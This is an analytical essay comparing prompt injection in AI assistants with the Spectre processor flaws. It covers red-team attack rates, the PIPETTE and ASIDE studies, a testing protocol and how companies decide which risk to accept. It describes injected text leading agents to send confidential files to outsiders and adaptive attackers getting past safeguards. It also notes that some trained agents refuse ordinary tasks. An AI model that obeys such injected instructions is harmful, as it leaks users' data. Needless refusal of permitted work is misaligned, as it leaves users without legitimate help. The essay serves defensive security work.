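The main reason, shown in the third row, is that the formula treats successes as if they were spread evenly across scenarios. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all, and about 15 succeeded, all in one scenario. The formula gives every scenario a 0.54% chance of success per attempt, but that one scenario had a chance of about 7.5%, and no attempt succeeded in the other 13. More attempts at the weak scenario soon add nothing, because the attacker has already succeeded there.

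If scenarios differ in difficulty but attempts within each one are independent, the formula never underestimates the success rate over many attempts, and usually overestimates it. But attempts within a scenario are not independent. An injection that resembles the last one will often fail for the same reason, which lowers the success rate. An attacker who learns from failures can raise it, and could in principle push it above the formula's estimate. A developer therefore has to measure the success rate over many attempts directly.

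Averages over scenarios can also make a product seem safer than it is. If a company's product resembles the one scenario that Shade broke, an attacker with 200 attempts will almost certainly succeed, whatever happened in the other 13. Attackers can choose where to attack and have good reason to choose the weakest place.

### Why fixed sets of attacks overstate security

A fixed set of test attacks contains only those that somebody has already found. A model can resist all of them and still fail against a new one, particularly if its developer has trained it on similar attacks. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps changing the attack in response to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

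In Anthropic's computer-use tests, the attack success rate depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. An earlier version of Shade had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting, even after 200 attempts. Opus 4.5 had already reached the same score, so Gray Swan built a stronger attacker, which found gaps the earlier one had been too weak to find and produced the 78.6% success rate.

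A perfect score with safeguards on also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. This result was for auto mode, which combines injection detection with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With both off, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. The result is still impressive, since the same safeguards reduced the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 from 71 to zero.

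Adaptive tests can also overstate the risk. Anthropic points out that its automated attackers get many attempts and practise on the test scenarios themselves, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This objection is fair for a company's private system but weaker for a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on a personal account and then send the victim a single email. The developer of a hosted model may be able to detect that practice in its logs, which no chip maker can do.

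Small tests also produce odd results by chance. In Anthropic's coding tests, Shade broke 8 of 40 scenarios against Mythos 5 without safeguards and 11 with them, even though the share of successful attempts fell slightly. A difference of three scenarios is too small to show that the safeguards helped the attacker.

### A larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence

Developers often use the attacks they find in testing to train the next version of a model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes a model more robust. It used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each attacked two small open models on 560 practice tasks and saved every injection that worked. The researchers then trained separate copies of each model on the two collections, using either reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, or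 supervised training, which has the model copy its own behaviour from runs without an attack.

They tested the results on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack absent from training. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three.

| Model and training method | Attacks from RL-Hammer | Tasks hijacked afterwards | Attacks from PISmith | Tasks hijacked afterwards |
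|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 4,282 | 6 of 40 | 7,132 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 10 of 40 | 1,783 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 1,671 | 6 of 40 | 1,783 | 8 of 40 |

Training on the larger collection left the agent easier to hijack than training on the smaller one in three of the four cases. This does not show that training on attacks is worse than no training. Most of the evidence is in the first row. In the other rows the difference is only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance, and for Llama the two collections were almost the same size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The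 rates therefore apply to known weak spots rather than everyday use.

He and colleagues attribute this to the attackers reusing a few techniques. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in text, so a reworded attack can look new while relying on the same trick. To check this, the researchers had a language model sort the successful attacks by technique, then measured how well the techniques collected so far explained attacks from a separate set. For both tools, the score stopped improving early in the run, even as the number of attacks kept growing. This supports the explanation better than the hijacking rates alone, though it relies on a language model's judgement of which techniques are alike.

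PIPETTE, the researchers' system, gives the attacker extra credit for a working attack whose technique is not yet in the collection. It also changes how the agent learns from those attacks. In tests of PIPETTE on three models, adaptive attackers with about 250 attempts per task hijacked between zero and four of the 40 tasks.

The study also shows why a test has to include ordinary tasks. An agent that stops whenever a document looks suspicious will resist nearly every injection but be useless. Before training, Llama completed 40.2% of tasks that contained no attack. After supervised training on the RL-Hammer collection, its hijacking rate was low, but it completed only 15.5% of these tasks. With PIPETTE, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9%, slightly more than the 61.9% before any training.

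### A test protocol

Take the assistant that reads an employee's email and can search her files and send messages. Its developer could test the mitigations as follows.

1. **State the boundary.** Write a claim that somebody else can try to disprove, such as "no text in an incoming email can cause the assistant to send a company file to an address the employee has not approved." List what the claim depends on, including the assistant's permissions and whether approval prompts are on. The boundary should also cover what the assistant writes. Cross describes tests by OpenAI's red team in which an injection got agents to copy it into emails and shared files, where other agents could pick it up.

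2. **Test adaptively, on the product as customers get it.** Tell the testers how the defences work and let them revise their attacks after each failure. Include every fallback model, then repeat the test with individual layers off to find out which ones are doing the work. Count the distinct techniques that succeed as well as the number of successful messages, and keep some techniques out of training so that they remain a real test.

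3. **Report by attempts.** Give the share of individual attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios broken after, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Publish the counts behind the percentages, since "8 of 14" tells readers much more about the uncertainty than "57.1%". State the surface, the safeguards, the exact model version and how long the model was allowed to think. On one Gray Swan benchmark, extended thinking raised the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%, although it had helped in the computer-use test. Report how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes, both with and without an attack present.

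4. **Retest old findings on each release.** A new model, a looser classifier or an extra permission can reopen a gap, just as an optimisation in Chrome's V8 engine once deleted its Spectre protections. Fixed sets are well suited to this job. Anthropic stopped reporting one Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases, which makes sense for measuring progress. But a developer can still run such a benchmark internally, where a sudden failure would reveal that something had broken.

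5. **Allow outside testers.** VentureBeat reports that within days of the launch of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, the security company PromptArmor got it to send out confidential files with no human approval. The data left through an Anthropic address that the product's own restrictions allowed, so a test of the model alone could not have exposed the whole problem. Outsiders need permission to test, a way to report what they find, and the right to publish after an agreed period. They should also keep some scenarios secret from the developer, so that nobody can train on them. This has a cost, because Gray Swan's secrecy also prevented Anthropic from investigating why extended thinking had made Opus 4.6 easier to attack. Once a test is retired, its owner can give the developer the scenarios and the model's responses.

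## Deciding which risk to accept and saying so

Developers can test how often a mitigation fails, but someone still has to decide whether that failure rate is acceptable. In 2026 AMD and Intel received the same report of a gap in their Spectre protections and made opposite decisions.

On February 5, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT told both companies about a class of attack they call TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use". Many Spectre protections clean or isolate the branch predictor so that nothing an attacker planted there can influence the kernel. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* explains that the predictor can't be cleaned and used at the same instant, and that code running in between can contaminate it again. The researchers caused wrong predictions on processors from both companies.

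The researchers demonstrated a complete attack only on AMD processors. On an AMD Zen 2 machine with Linux's default protections switched on, they read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy, according to The Hacker News. Reading a megabyte at that speed would take just over two days. But the file that holds a Linux system's password hashes (scrambled passwords, which a thief still has to crack) is much smaller, and the researchers copied it in five of ten attempts. An attacker needs no special privileges but must already be able to run a program on the machine.

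### One report, two decisions

AMD decided to fix the problem. Two of its engineers wrote a change to Linux, dated June 2, and the company published a notice on August 6, six months after the report. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and adds that the problem appears to be associated with how Linux implements the protection.

Intel decided that its existing advice was enough. In *TONTOU* (2026), it relates the findings to Branch History Injection and another known type of attack, both of which its guidance already covers. It adds that it has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on Intel processors and plans no further guidance at this time. Arm took a similar position.

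The evidence partly supports Intel. In tests on kernel code, the researchers caused wrong predictions at a rate of 0.22% on one Intel chip and 0.037% on another, compared with 0.75% on the AMD Zen 2. A wrong prediction leaks nothing unless the kernel already contains suitable code, and nobody has demonstrated the whole attack on Intel. Trujillo and Yan believe it is possible, because earlier research found such code in kernels. MIT News reports that cleaning the predictor a second time looks workable on AMD but might make the attack more reliable on Intel, although newer Intel chips have an instruction that appears to help.

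Intel used neither argument in its notice, and the reasons it gave are weaker. Spectre's discoverers warn on their website that the attack leaves no traces in ordinary log files, so a lack of observed attacks proves little. The Hacker News also found that the guidance, last updated in May 2025, does not mention the kind of event TONTOU depends on.

Neither AMD's notice nor MIT's announcement gave customers everything they needed. AMD's notice listed the affected processors but gave no patch reference, Linux version or CVE number, so an owner could not learn from it that a fix existed. Someone who installs updates routinely would get the fix without knowing it. An administrator who has to find which of a thousand servers are still exposed would need the title of the code change, which neither document included.

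Intel's notice made it clear to owners that no further help was coming, but it did not include which processors the researchers had tested or what they had found. Those details matter because the same nominal protection worked on one Intel processor generation and failed on another, while Intel gives the same guidance for all of them.

On the same day, AMD was more forthcoming about an unrelated flaw in much older processors. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) states that these processors no longer receive security updates and that an attacker would already need administrator privileges to exploit the flaw. Owners may disagree with AMD about how much that requirement limits the danger, but they know no patch is coming and can replace the machine if they need a fix.

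### Leaving the choice to the owner

A chip maker can't know what each of its processors is used for, so owners have always made part of the decision. In 2018 Manion told the US Senate that public attention to Meltdown and Spectre had arguably exceeded the actual risk, and that users should consider carefully whether they needed the updates, given the side effects and the slowdown.

Individual users had less to gain from the protections than shared clouds did, but a malicious web page can attack even a computer that nobody else uses. A home user therefore has good reason to keep the browser's protections on, along with the operating system protections they depend on.

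To act on such advice, administrators used to have to choose among many mitigations by name. Since 2025, Linux has let them choose by type of attacker instead. *Attack Vector Controls*, in the Linux kernel documentation, encourages them to work out which types are relevant to a machine and disable protection against the rest to regain speed.

| Type of attack | What the attacker controls and targets | When an owner might switch protection off |
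|---|---|---|
| User to kernel | A program, against the kernel | Every program on the machine is trusted |
| User to user | A program, against another program | Every program on the machine is trusted |
| Guest to host | A virtual machine, against the computer it runs on | Every virtual machine is trusted |
| Guest to guest | A virtual machine, against another one | There is only one virtual machine, or all are trusted |
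| Cross-thread | A program or virtual machine, against its neighbour on the same core | Nothing untrusted ever shares a core |

Some of these choices depend on others. To protect virtual machines from one another, an administrator also has to protect the host, because a malicious guest could otherwise reach another guest's data through the host's kernel.

In *cpu: Define attack vectors*, the AMD engineer Kaplan (2025) left the default settings largely unchanged, so an owner who does nothing keeps the usual protection. But even the defaults involve accepting some risk, because they leave hyper-threading on.

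Linux developers add new vulnerabilities to these groups as researchers find them, so administrators don't have to revise their settings each time. But an administrator who turned off protections for a whole group in 2025 would also be unprotected against a much worse attack of the same type found in 2027, without anyone having decided to accept that risk. Administrators who use these controls should therefore write down their reason, such as "only our own software runs here", and check now and then that it is still true.

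Sometimes the makers choose which risk to accept for everyone. In 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, agreed with Intel to drop Spectre protections from the software that runs general calculations on Intel's graphics chips. Their reasoning, quoted in Schneier's post about the decision, was that the kernel already had defences against Spectre, and a second set in the graphics software no longer added enough security to justify the slowdown.

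The change was expected to speed up work done on the graphics chip by up to 20%, which would shorten a ten-hour job to about eight hours and 20 minutes. Other programs get no faster. The kernel's own protections stayed on, so the change was much smaller than Schneier's title, *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, suggests. People who run a modified kernel without those protections are the most exposed, and Canonical and Intel relied on a warning message to alert them.

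### What is known of real attacks

Schneier agreed with Canonical's decision because Spectre attacks are hard to get working and criminals have easier ways into a computer. Almost nine years after disclosure, there is still very little public evidence of anyone using Spectre to steal data outside a laboratory, which fits his view. The discoverers said they did not know whether anyone had abused the flaws. Attackers may have found the method too much trouble, the mitigations may have stopped them, or some thefts may have gone unnoticed, and the public record isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

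Prompt injection has a similar gap between the attention it gets and the harm on record. On August 4, 2026, OWASP released a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a list of the main security risks in products built on language models. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with contributing. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row. But *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked the risks only by the number of recorded incidents.

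Cyber Security News reports that the OWASP project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. In calculating its ranking, the project gave these data a weight of about 25% and a vote among practitioners about 75%. A risk that practitioners consider the most serious can therefore rank first even if very few of the incidents involved it.

OWASP argues that the count is low because security teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean examples reach a public database. This is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it, because there would also be few incidents if attackers ignored the weakness. Some injections may also be recorded as a different risk. If a company finds that customer records have leaked and never works out why, the incident will probably count as a disclosure of sensitive information, the second-ranked risk. For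 that risk, the practitioners' vote and the incident count agreed closely.

Neither EchoLeak nor ShadowLeak has any publicly known victims, which is consistent with the low count. OWASP's ranking mainly reflects what experienced people think deserves effort, so a company can't infer from the first-place ranking that attacks are common. It also can't infer from the low count that its own assistant is safe.

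### Who can reach the weakness

The two thin records don't justify the same decision, because an attacker needs much less access to attack a language model. To use TONTOU, an attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine, and many computers never run a stranger's program outside the browser. An attacker who can do that can often try simpler attacks, which is Schneier's argument for not worrying too much about Spectre.

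A stranger can attack a mail assistant just by sending an email. This may be the easiest way into many companies, so they can't safely assume that attackers will prefer another route.

Spectre attacks read data, often slowly, whereas an injected instruction can also make an assistant send, delete or buy things. OWASP's voters seem to have had this in mind when they moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. The term means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires.

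A prompt injection is text, so a service that records its model's input keeps a copy of the attack. After a few years, a company could say with some confidence how often people had attacked its assistant. Processor owners have no comparable record of Spectre attacks.

Linux lets a machine's owner switch off protection against attackers who can't reach the machine. This works because an administrator can list the programs on a server. It is hard to copy for an AI assistant that reads email, since nobody can list everyone who might send one. The nearest equivalent is an assistant that reads only documents the company's own staff wrote, though even those may contain text pasted from a website.

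### When the remaining risk is too high

David C tells people who build on language models that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection, it may not be a good use for a language model.

The companies that sell the models agree that some risk will remain. In a December 2025 post on hardening its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering. Anthropic had written the previous month that no browser agent was immune, and that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. Both companies were also announcing better defences, so they were not advising customers to stop using their products, but customers who read these statements would find it hard to claim later that they had not been told of the risk.

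David C's rule doesn't define "tolerate". One way to apply it is to follow OWASP's advice and assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's own defences. The developer then considers what could happen next, given the model's tools and data. Most companies could tolerate a misleading summary of a newsletter. If the result could be a payment nobody can reverse or a wrong instruction to a hospital pump, the developer has to take that ability away from the model or give the job to conventional software.

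This test can be too strict because it ignores how unlikely the attack may be, and people accept small chances of terrible outcomes whenever they drive. It is still a good place to start, since the developer knows which tools the model has but usually has only a rough idea of how often someone will attack it.

A model's developer has a larger decision to make because it chooses for all its customers at once. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

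The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, which he announced in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but thinks the right choices can make them very small. The pause illustrates how the acceptable failure rate depends on the model. If a filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand, the miss may do no harm when the model behind it can provide little more information than a textbook, but it could be disastrous when the model can plan an attack better than most experts. A developer that improves its models without improving its filters is taking on more risk, even if the filters'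 test scores stay the same.

Anthropic gave up sales by pausing, which makes the decision more credible than a promise. But the company set the standard itself, and Amodei's description of it contains no figure that an outsider could check. The pause also concerns misuse by the model's own users, so it provides little evidence about whether an assistant that reads strangers' email is safe enough to sell. Amodei wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, which could give outsiders a better view of such decisions.

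### Writing the decision down

Whoever accepts a risk should put the decision in writing, so that the people affected can object and later staff can tell when the reasons no longer apply. A usable statement covers the boundary that the developer does not guarantee, the measured rate at which attacks cross it, the worst outcome, who would bear that outcome, and what would lead the developer to reconsider the decision.

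The TONTOU notices gave little detail on most of these points. AMD named the protection that might fail but gave no rate. Intel used the words "at this time" to leave open the possibility of further guidance but did not describe what would change its mind, so customers could not tell from the notice whether a complete attack on an Intel chip would be enough.

The worst outcome depends on how people set the product up, so the statement of accepted risk has to name the settings. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could get Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated the flaw high by default, but critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking". Claude for Chrome failed to check whether a click was genuine,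 an ordinary bug that belongs on a list of repairs. But the demonstration is also a useful guide to what an attacker could reach through this kind of assistant by any route.

Who bears the risk is easy to get wrong, because the person who signs the statement is often not the one who gets hurt. If a mail assistant leaks a salary file, the leak harms every employee listed in it, most of whom may never have used the assistant.

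The following statement is for the assistant that reads an employee's email, searches her files and sends messages after she approves them. The figures are invented.

| Point | Statement for the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Boundary not guaranteed | Text in an incoming email may change what the assistant writes, which files it opens and which messages it proposes. Software outside the model prevents it from sending a message that the employee has not approved. We do not guarantee that she will notice a harmful one. |
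| Measured rate | Outside testers who knew our defences made 100 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In 12 of the 4,000 attempts (0.3%), spread over 3 scenarios, the assistant proposed sending a confidential file to a stranger. In a separate trial, 2 of 50 employees (4%) approved such a message. Both tests used the current model with every safeguard on. |
| Worst outcome | Any file the employee can open goes to an outsider, and nobody can get it back. |
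| Who bears it | The company, and the staff and customers whose details are in the file. The head of security accepted the risk on the company's behalf and informed the staff council. |
| What reopens the decision | A new model or fallback model, a new tool or permission, any change to the approval step, one confirmed leak, a published attack that works in more than 3 of our scenarios, or the passing of six months. |

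A statement like this lets the company estimate what it is accepting. Suppose it has 1,000 employees, and each receives one malicious email a month, or 12,000 a year in total. If the two rates apply to those emails and are independent, the expected number of leaks a year is

12,000 × 0.003 × 0.04 ≈ 1.4.

This estimate is rough. The testers knew the defences and made repeated attempts, so ordinary attackers may succeed less often. But a careful attacker may write a message that both fools the model and looks harmless to the employee. The two failures would then not be independent, and the true number could be higher. The 4% is also based on two people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, which gives a range of about 0.2 to 5 leaks a year.

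Most companies would probably not accept losing a confidential file every year, even though the estimate is so uncertain. The head of security could commission better filters, but they would have to stop about 93% of the attacks that now succeed to reduce the estimate to one leak in ten years. She could instead remove the assistant's permission to send anything outside the company. An injected instruction could still produce a false message to a colleague, such as a request to pay an invoice, so she would then test for that and record it as the worst outcome.

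## How long the response takes and what replaces the patches

A company that accepts a risk for six months needs some idea of what could change in that time. The processor makers' response to Spectre and Meltdown ran on four clocks, and people often use the word "fix" for the end of any of them:

- **First patch:** customers can install a mitigation.
- **Stable patch:** they can leave it installed without new trouble.
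- **Redesigned product:** they can buy something without the weakness.
- **Replacement:** the last vulnerable machine goes out of use.

### The four clocks for processors

The risk was described in print in 1995, 22 years before Project Zero reported working attacks in June 2017. Most users got their first patches about seven months later, in January 2018.

Stable patches took longer. On January 22, Intel had to tell customers to stop installing its microcode. By mid-March, about ten weeks after disclosure, it had released microcode for all its products of the previous five years, according to CRN's *Intel CEO Krzanich* (2018). The dangerous error in Microsoft's update for Windows 7 became known later that month, so owners of those machines waited even longer for a stable patch.

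Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, promised in late January 2018 to build fixes into the company's chips that year. By March, bit-tech reports, the promise covered only some of the variants. TechPowerUp (2018) reprinted his March statement, in which he said software would address Spectre variant 1. For Spectre variant 2 and Meltdown, Intel was adding partitions to the processor, which he compared to "protective walls" between applications and privilege levels.

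The first of these chips, laptop processors called Whiskey Lake, arrived on August 28, 2018, almost 15 months after the report. Tyson (2018) describes them as Intel's first with hardware fixes for Meltdown and for Foreshadow, a related attack. Intel didn't mention the fixes at the launch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Whiskey Lake Brings In-Silicon Meltdown and Foreshadow Fixes*, it confirmed them when a reporter asked, and confirmed that the Amber Lake chips launched alongside had none.

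Whiskey Lake still relied on software for variant 1, and on software and microcode for variant 2. Cascade Lake, a server design, added some hardware protection against variant 2. AnandTech's *Intel's Keynote at CES 2019* (2019) gave March to May of that year as the expected window for Cascade Lake's full retail launch.

Replacing the hardware has been the slowest part of the response. iTnews' *Intel releases first Meltdown-and-Spectre-proof CPUs* reports complaints from Intel and Microsoft that people were keeping their PCs for more than five years on average. At that rate, a PC bought the day before disclosure would have been due for replacement in 2023 or later. Some machines in use in 2018 were also too old for Intel's round of microcode updates, which covered five years of processors.

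By 2022 the newest Intel chips in Behrens's tests no longer needed the slow Meltdown patches. Researchers are still finding new variants of Spectre. In August 2026 researchers demonstrated Spectre on RISC-V chips and described TONTOU, which gets past protections on AMD processors. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that reading Linux's password file with TONTOU takes 18 minutes. Branch Target Reuse, the attack on browser compilers that Kovacs reported, followed in September.

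### Why redesign took so long

A processor takes years to develop, so the chips that Intel launched in 2018 were well advanced before anyone reported Meltdown. Intel could add a fix only where it was already making new silicon. AnandTech's *Intel's New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors* describes a launch in which three new desktop chips had hardware fixes for Meltdown and Foreshadow. The Core-X chips in the same launch had neither fix because Intel was reusing an existing design, so customers who bought them faced another five-year wait for hardware fixes.

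Redesign can also bring new weaknesses. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, two recent branch prediction flaws, Indirect Target Selection and Indirect Branch Predictor Delayed Updates, affect Ice Lake, Tiger Lake and Rocket Lake, all of which Intel launched after the 2018 disclosure. Neither affects the older Skylake server chips, although those have a different prediction flaw that needs a software mitigation. Some of Intel's newest designs, including Granite Rapids and Panther Lake, have neither flaw.

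Owners of old machines may not learn whether a new flaw affects them. Intel warns that the table may omit processors past the end of their service life, and that it may not evaluate them. Some customers can arrange extended servicing, but Intel doesn't offer it for every processor.

Designers and programmers also had no agreed statement of what a processor may leak. Without one, a chip maker can't tell whether a new shortcut leaks more than is allowed, and an operating system developer can't tell which protections are safe to leave out. After each new attack, people have to argue again about what counts as a flaw.

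### A contract between hardware and software

Behrens and his colleagues at MIT proposed the unmapped speculation contract. Under this contract, the contents of memory missing from the current page table can't influence anything inside the processor, even during work that the processor later discards.

The formal version compares two states of a computer, *s* and *s*′. Let *A* stand for everything inside the processor, including its registers, caches and predictors, and let *M* stand for the contents of all the memory in the current page table. For any two states, the contract for a single core requires that

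if *A*(*s*) = *A*(*s*′) and *M*(*s*) = *M*(*s*′), then *A*(step(*s*)) = *A*(step(*s*′)),

where "step" means one clock cycle. Suppose two computers are identical except that an unlisted page holds a 7 in one and a 9 in the other. If their processors are still identical after the next cycle, nothing an attacker could measure inside them reveals which number is which. As long as the page stays unlisted, the same reasoning applies to the cycle after that.

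The researchers built Ward, their experimental kernel, on this promise. Ward gives each program a full page table and a short one that includes only kernel data the program could safely learn. A request to the kernel starts on the short table, without most of the slow mitigations. If the kernel tries to access data that isn't in the short table, this causes a fault, and Ward switches to the full table and turns the mitigations on. If a developer overlooks a rare case where this happens, Ward runs slightly slower but doesn't expose a secret.

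Ward ran within 5% of its speed without mitigations on 18 of 30 operating system tests. The worst case, switching between two programs, took 4.3 times as long as it did without mitigations. Ward also needed 2 megabytes for a second copy of the kernel's code and 32 kilobytes of extra stack for each thread.

The contract doesn't protect secrets that are already in the processor, such as the contents of a system register, so Ward handles those attacks as Linux does. The original Meltdown and Foreshadow attacks could read unlisted memory, so on chips with those flaws the contract holds only if the operating system avoids certain patterns in its page tables. AMD has stated in writing that its processors don't speculate into memory outside the valid page tables. Behrens found no explicit position from Intel, but inferred one because Intel treated Meltdown and Foreshadow as hardware bugs and fixed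 them.

Ward is also a research system. In Linux, the team managed to run only one very simple request entirely on the short table, and dividing up the rest of Linux's data remained an open problem. Still, a promise of this kind lets the two industries work separately, because chip designers can change their predictors freely as long as they keep the promise.

### The same clocks for language models

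The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C., who counts CaMeL, from 2025, among the first major publications on containing it through design. By early 2026, about four years after the term appeared, Anthropic was publishing attack rates that customers could use, broken down by kind of work and number of attempts.

For a single attack technique, AI companies can move much faster.

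| Clock | Processors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| First patch | About 7 months after the report | 18 days for the new Fable 5 classifier, counted from the government's order; about 4 months for EchoLeak |
| Stable patch | At least 10 weeks after disclosure | About 2 months for Fable 5's biology classifier, which at first caught too much harmless work |
| Redesigned product | Almost 15 months for Meltdown; none for Spectre | None |
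| Replacement | More than 5 years for an average PC | When the developer retires a hosted model; no end date for open-weight copies |

The top two rows are encouraging, but they concern individual techniques and filters. Nothing in the third row has started to ship, so developers can't yet estimate how long those changes will take.

Limits enforced outside the model could serve as the redesigned product that replaces the patches, if they hold up against attacks. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reported that it was still unknown whether they withstand a strong attacker who knows the policy they enforce and optimises against it.

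### Two older precedents

David C uses SQL injection as a warning about timing. People first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. By then SQL was a core part of many websites, and few of them had dealt with the risk. A decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults, and the weakness is now rare.

Most of that delay came from slow adoption. Parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's text from running as a command, were available well before the peak, but many programmers didn't use them. Once common tools used them by default, they protected even programmers who had never heard of SQL injection. If prompt injection followed the same course, the worst years would come in the 2030s and the problem would then fade.

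Prompt injection may not fade, because nobody has an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models that could be made a default. Better defaults could still reduce the damage. A toolkit for building assistants might block any assistant that reads strangers' email from sending files, unless the developer changed the setting. Injections would be as common as before, but fewer would lead to a leak.

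Pant and colleagues prefer to compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow. In that attack, a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it, and the processor can end up running the excess as instructions. The weakness had been documented by 1972, and Pant and colleagues estimate that containing it took roughly three decades. Compilers began adding checks for overwritten memory in 1998. In 2003 AMD added a setting that marks memory as data the processor must not run. Later programming languages made most such errors impossible.

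This history fits AI better in one respect, since no single measure was enough. But AMD's setting worked because processors already have a separate operation for running instructions, and the hardware can block it on marked memory. A language model has no such operation, so the 30-year estimate could be too short for AI as easily as too long.

### What could make AI faster or slower

The strongest reason to expect a faster response is that models change often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, while Intel needed well over a year to change a chip. AI developers can therefore repeat experiments more quickly than chip makers can. Opus 5 was also much more resistant than Opus 4.8 to Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks.

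But these releases are new versions of the same kind of model. Their better training and filters correspond to patches. Frequent releases will bring a redesign into use sooner only once someone has developed one.

Developers of hosted models can also update every user at once, which removes most of the replacement problem. Some of it remains because a company that has adjusted its product to one version of a model has good reason to keep using it for as long as the developer allows.

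Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red find weaknesses faster than people do. Criminals can automate too, so the advantage depends on who has the better attacker and whether the defender can test before release. For now, the large developers have the better attackers for their own models and can test those models before release.

Open-weight models have neither. Anyone with a copy can study it in private indefinitely and use the weights to calculate which text is most likely to work. *SecPO* (2026) tested a new training method against such attackers on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, although the method was not designed to stop them. One attack succeeded 5.8% of the time, down from 8.7% with an older method, and another succeeded 10.6% of the time, up from 9.7%. These rates are fairly low, but an attacker with a private copy can test messages on it, discard the failures and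 send only one that worked.

Agents built on old assumptions will also outlast the models inside them. A company may switch its assistant to a new model in an afternoon but keep the permissions it granted two years earlier, when the assistant could do much less with them.

New capabilities can cancel out an improvement in the attack success rate. Suppose a new model halves the share of prompt injections that succeed, from 2% to 1%, but is so much more useful that the company has it read five times as many outside documents. If the share of malicious documents stays the same, the number of successful injections goes up by a factor of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the company also lets the model make payments, each success can do more harm.

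AI developers will probably keep producing individual patches faster than the chip makers. There is much less reason to expect them to end the underlying problem faster, because that depends on an idea nobody has yet shown to work.

### Separating instructions from data inside the model

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still treats this separation as an open problem. The possible solutions it lists include blocks of text that the model can't execute, attention mechanisms that account for where text came from, and outside software that decides which content may authorise an action. According to the survey, the hard part is making labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

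Researchers have tested several ways to give a model such labels.

| Design | Where the label enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structured queries | Reserved marker tokens, plus training to obey only the instruction channel | Part of the evidence that separation by training can work |
| ISE | A learned shift added to each token's embedding | No consistent gain in Zverev and colleagues' separation test |
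| ASIDE | A fixed 90-degree rotation of the embeddings of data | Separation scores 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher |
| AIR | A signal added in every layer of the model | 1.6 to 9.2 times more robust to attacks that use the model's weights |

Zverev and colleagues, who developed ASIDE, used 9,160 pairs of instructions and data to measure how well models keep the two separate. They inserted an unrelated instruction into one part or the other. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. ASIDE scored higher than the ordinary design on every model they tried, with little change in how useful the answers were.

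They also showed that the rotation itself helped the model resist planted instructions. When they took a finished ASIDE model and gave a planted instruction the embeddings of a genuine one, the model followed it almost twice as often.

Better separation did not always improve security. On the harder of the two injection benchmarks described earlier, ASIDE lowered the attack success rate on a Mistral model from 24.3% to 10.8%, but the rate rose from 45.3% to 50.2% on the smaller of two Llama 2 models.

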